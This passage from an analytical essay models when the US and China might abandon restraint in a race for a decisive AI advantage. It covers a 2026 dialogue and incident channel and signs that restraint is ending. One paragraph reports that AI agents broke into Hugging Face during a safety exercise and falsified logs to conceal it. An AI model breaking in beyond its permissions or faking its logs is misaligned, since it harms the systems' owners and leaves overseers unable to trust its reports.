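For a prize worth 100 points the break-even chance is about 0.20, so the doubter should hold back and the believer should defect.

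The conditions matter most in the last link, the chance that the rival fails to respond. For an ordinary bid, a doubter might put that chance at only 20%. But a leader that already has AI able to disarm a nuclear power, and has kept its lead, has probably overcome many of the rival's possible responses, so the doubter raises the figure to 50%. Using 20% would have more than halved an estimate that was already small.

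A doubter's decision is much harder to change than a believer's. If new evidence made the doubter certain of any one link, *q* would rise to 0.08 at most. Certainty about two links would raise it to about 0.20 at most, roughly the break-even chance. The believer would change course after learning that a single link, such as conversion, has less than about a 39% chance. Counting disarming and outgrowing as separate routes could double the doubter's total, but only to about 0.05.

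A smaller prize can also reverse the believer's decision. If lasting control were worth only 50 points, the break-even chance would be 0.44, and even the believer should hold back. The doubter would defect only if the prize were worth about 750 points or more.

### Adding suspicion

A government may also fear that its rival will defect first. Let *b* be the chance that the rival defects this year. The payoffs are the same as before, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose also that each government has the same chance of winning if it defects alone, that a beaten government gets a payoff of zero in every later year, and that neither wins if both defect at once.

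With *q* at 0.15, if the rival holds back, restraint is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × (0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 10), or 26.15. Restraint is better by 3.85. If the rival defects, a government that held back gets nothing this year. It then has an 85% chance of ordinary rivalry, worth ten points, and a 15% chance of having lost for good, which comes to 7.65. Defecting as well would have earned it 10, which is better by 2.35. Restraint remains the better choice as long as

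(1 − *b*) × 3.85 ≥ *b* × 2.35,

which holds for *b* up to 3.85 / 6.2, or about 0.62.

| Winning chance (*q*) | Highest *b* restraint survives, if the suspicion lasts one year | Highest *b*, if it returns every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.003 |

The middle column assumes that a rival who holds back this year will hold back forever, which is why it looks reassuring. Without that assumption, as in the last column, restraint is worth [3(1 − *b*) + 9*b*(1 − *q*)] / [1 − 0.9(1 − *b*)]. This value falls quickly as *b* rises, because a small yearly risk adds up. Restraint can therefore survive one alarming year much better than it can survive permanent mild distrust.

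How much suspicion a doubter can tolerate also depends on whether it thinks the rival's bid would work. Suppose a government puts its own chance of winning at 2.4% and expects the same suspicion every year. If it thinks the rival's chance is equally small, it should hold back as long as *b* is below about 20%. If it thinks the rival would win 41% of the time, the limit falls to about 13%. If it also values defeat at −100 points instead of zero, the limit is about 3%. A government that expects defeat to be catastrophic can therefore give up restraint over a slight suspicion, even with little hope of winning.

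### Five pairs of beliefs

In this table, believing means thinking that if the leader made a bid, its chance of winning would be above break-even. On current evidence, the leader is the United States and the laggard is China.

| Beliefs | Who breaks restraint | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doubt | Neither, for the sake of lasting control | No date | Breaches for ordinary gain, such as a company rushing out a dangerous model |
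| Only the leader believes | The leader | When its estimate passes the break-even chance | Secret training and withheld models, then satellites and interceptors |
| Only the laggard believes | The laggard | Before it expects the leader to pull away | Theft and sabotage, or at worst an attack |
| Both believe | Either, depending on who fears waiting more | Soon, and sooner still if both expect the same year | An open race, with sabotage |
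| Both doubt, but each thinks the other believes | Whichever becomes too suspicious first | When yearly suspicion passes its limit | Precautions that look like preparations, then a race |

The second row may be more dangerous than the fourth. A laggard that doubts anyone can win has little reason to watch for a bid or prepare sabotage, which makes the leader's bid more likely to succeed. Suppose the leader gives each of its first three links an 80% chance. It might also see an 80% chance that an inattentive rival won't respond in time, which makes *q* 0.41. If the rival believes in the danger and has prepared, the leader might put that last chance at 30%. Then *q* is 0.15 and the leader should hold back. But it can then tolerate only about a 2% yearly chance that the rival will defect first, and a frightened rival may easily seem more dangerous than that, so restraint between two believers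 is possible but fragile.

If only the laggard believes in a decisive AI advantage, the leader may not expect sabotage. It has no plan to dominate anyone, so it regards sabotage as unprovoked. It could try to reassure the laggard beforehand, but a promise not to use a future advantage is hard to believe, and a leader that doubts the advantage may see no need to offer more.

In the last row, both governments are wrong about each other and right about AI. Their mistake is less damaging if each also thinks the other's bid would fail, because the limit is then 20% a year instead of 13%. The limit applies to the chance that the rival defects, which is lower than the chance that it believes in a decisive advantage. If Beijing thought there was a 50% chance that Washington held that belief, and a 20% chance in any year that Washington would act on it if so, the yearly chance of defection, *b*, would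 be 10%.

The public evidence best fits a lopsided version of this last row. Leaders in both countries seem to expect a long contest, but some specialists think Beijing suspects Washington of seeking a decisive advantage.

### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), uses almost the same words but calls the subject "super intelligence". Neither government promised to limit or delay any AI work. Michael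 Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Because the talks require neither government to give anything up, they could continue under almost any combination of beliefs. A leader planning a secret bid for a decisive advantage would gain nothing by ending them and might find them useful as cover. Continued meetings are therefore weak evidence that either government intends to keep holding back.

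The channel could still make restraint last longer by reducing false suspicion. In the earlier example of spies watching for a bid for dominance, five in six alarms were false. Suppose a government asks its rival to explain each alarm. The explanations correctly settle 80% of the false alarms, but a cheating rival explains away 20% of the real ones. A government that responded only to the unexplained alarms would respond by mistake in about 2% of years instead of 10%, but it would catch 72% of real bids instead of 90%.

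Such explanations could have been needed already. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have seen American systems break in and try to cover it up, and would have had to guess whether anyone had ordered it.

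The two governments could settle such a case only if both had prepared. Paul Triolo told VOA that each would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks both leaders should quickly hear of any incident that affects nuclear command systems. By mid-November neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes also summarizes a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

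In prepared remarks on November 10, quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent said he expected the two sides in the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and to avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Beijing's public summary did not list testing as a subject. As of November 17 the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange.

The leaders met in Shenzhen two days later. Back in Washington, Trump said he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", although in September he had been reluctant to add any. He gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that pledge would work. The pledge was probably easy to make because, as Bessent said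 in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, it had "nothing to do with competition".

In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to base their relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that fairness includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, which ran in a China Watch supplement to the Los Angeles Times and is not the newspaper's own reporting. If Washington accepted that reading, it would in principle have renounced a bid for dominance. But the interpretation is Wang's, and a government that meant to keep a large lead could still claim that its lead was not absolute.

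The arrangement is most useful if both governments doubt that anyone can win and each is unsure what the other believes. Each can then truthfully tell the other about its doubts, and the other has some reason to believe it. If only the leader believes someone can win, it may keep the channel open but refuse to report incidents involving unreleased models, because the reports could reveal its attempt to win. If the laggard believes someone can win, it may treat every explanation as a possible lie. It may also want the channel mainly for intelligence, which is one reason Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

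A rule requiring each government to report accidents in its unreleased models would be a better test of their beliefs. Two governments that doubt AI can give a decisive advantage could both accept the rule, though they would lose some secrecy. A government secretly trying to gain such an advantage would have to refuse, lie or reveal its plan. Bessent's proposal to share testing methods is only a small step toward such a rule, because companies can share a method without disclosing which models they have tested.

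### Signs that a government treats restraint as temporary

A government that expected restraint to end would start to prepare for the time afterwards. Outsiders could see some of the preparations, but each has innocent explanations:

- **Officials name a year after which they will accept no limits.** This is the most worrying sign in theory, because a date that both sides know can make restraint unravel backward. But diplomats often set dates only to force another negotiation. The trade truce between the two countries runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and they have already extended it.
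- **A government stops reporting incidents, or answers questions slowly.** It may be hiding a project, or its companies may not have told it anything.
- **Laboratories stop selling their best models and use them only for their own research.** They may be building a lead, or they may think the models are too dangerous to release.
- **A government moves AI work to protected or military sites.** It may expect sabotage in response to a planned breach. It may also be worried about theft, or be following the advice of researchers who think well-defended data centers make a first strike less tempting.
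- **Nuclear forces go on higher alert, with more submarines at sea and mobile launchers out of their garrisons.** A government that feared a disarming strike would do this, but so would one expecting a crisis over Taiwan.
- **Leaders drop projects that pay off slowly in favor of quick gains.** If Beijing gave up its preference for domestic chips and bought every American chip it could, it might think that little time was left. It might also have concluded that its own chips were failing.

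The evidence from China on that last sign currently suggests patience. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy with a license, because China is trying to build its own. Renting better chips abroad may also have reduced their need for H200s.

An official in Beijing could easily misread the American chip rule of November 16 as a sign that Bessent, who runs the AI dialogue, was using it to buy time. Commerce issued the rule three days before the Shenzhen summit, but Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

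Washington's domestic politics are another possible explanation. The rule came during a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, who resigned, and a woman suspected of being a Chinese agent. Bessent had publicly faulted the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist a company tied to her. After the summit, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, but warned that China would then make its own, which implies that he expects the contest to continue.

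Several signs together are much stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a government has begun to treat restraint as temporary, then sees three signs, each twice as likely if it has as if it hasn't. If the signs are independent, the estimate rises to about 47%. If a single spy scandal produced all three, they are little more evidence than one sign, and the estimate rises only to about 18%.

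Friendly gestures can mislead too. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen and hugged him, breaking nearly five decades of precedent, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Its reporters suggest that Beijing saw warmth as its best way to stop further chip controls, a goal a government would have whether it expected a long contest or a short one.

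At the start of the same meeting, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem while both men were in charge. If restraint depends on the two men, both governments already know its end date, because Trump's term ends in January 2029. In theory, restraint would unravel backwards from that date if each side expected the other to defect afterwards regardless of earlier behavior. If Beijing instead expects the next president to judge China by its record, it has a reason to keep holding back until then and afterwards.
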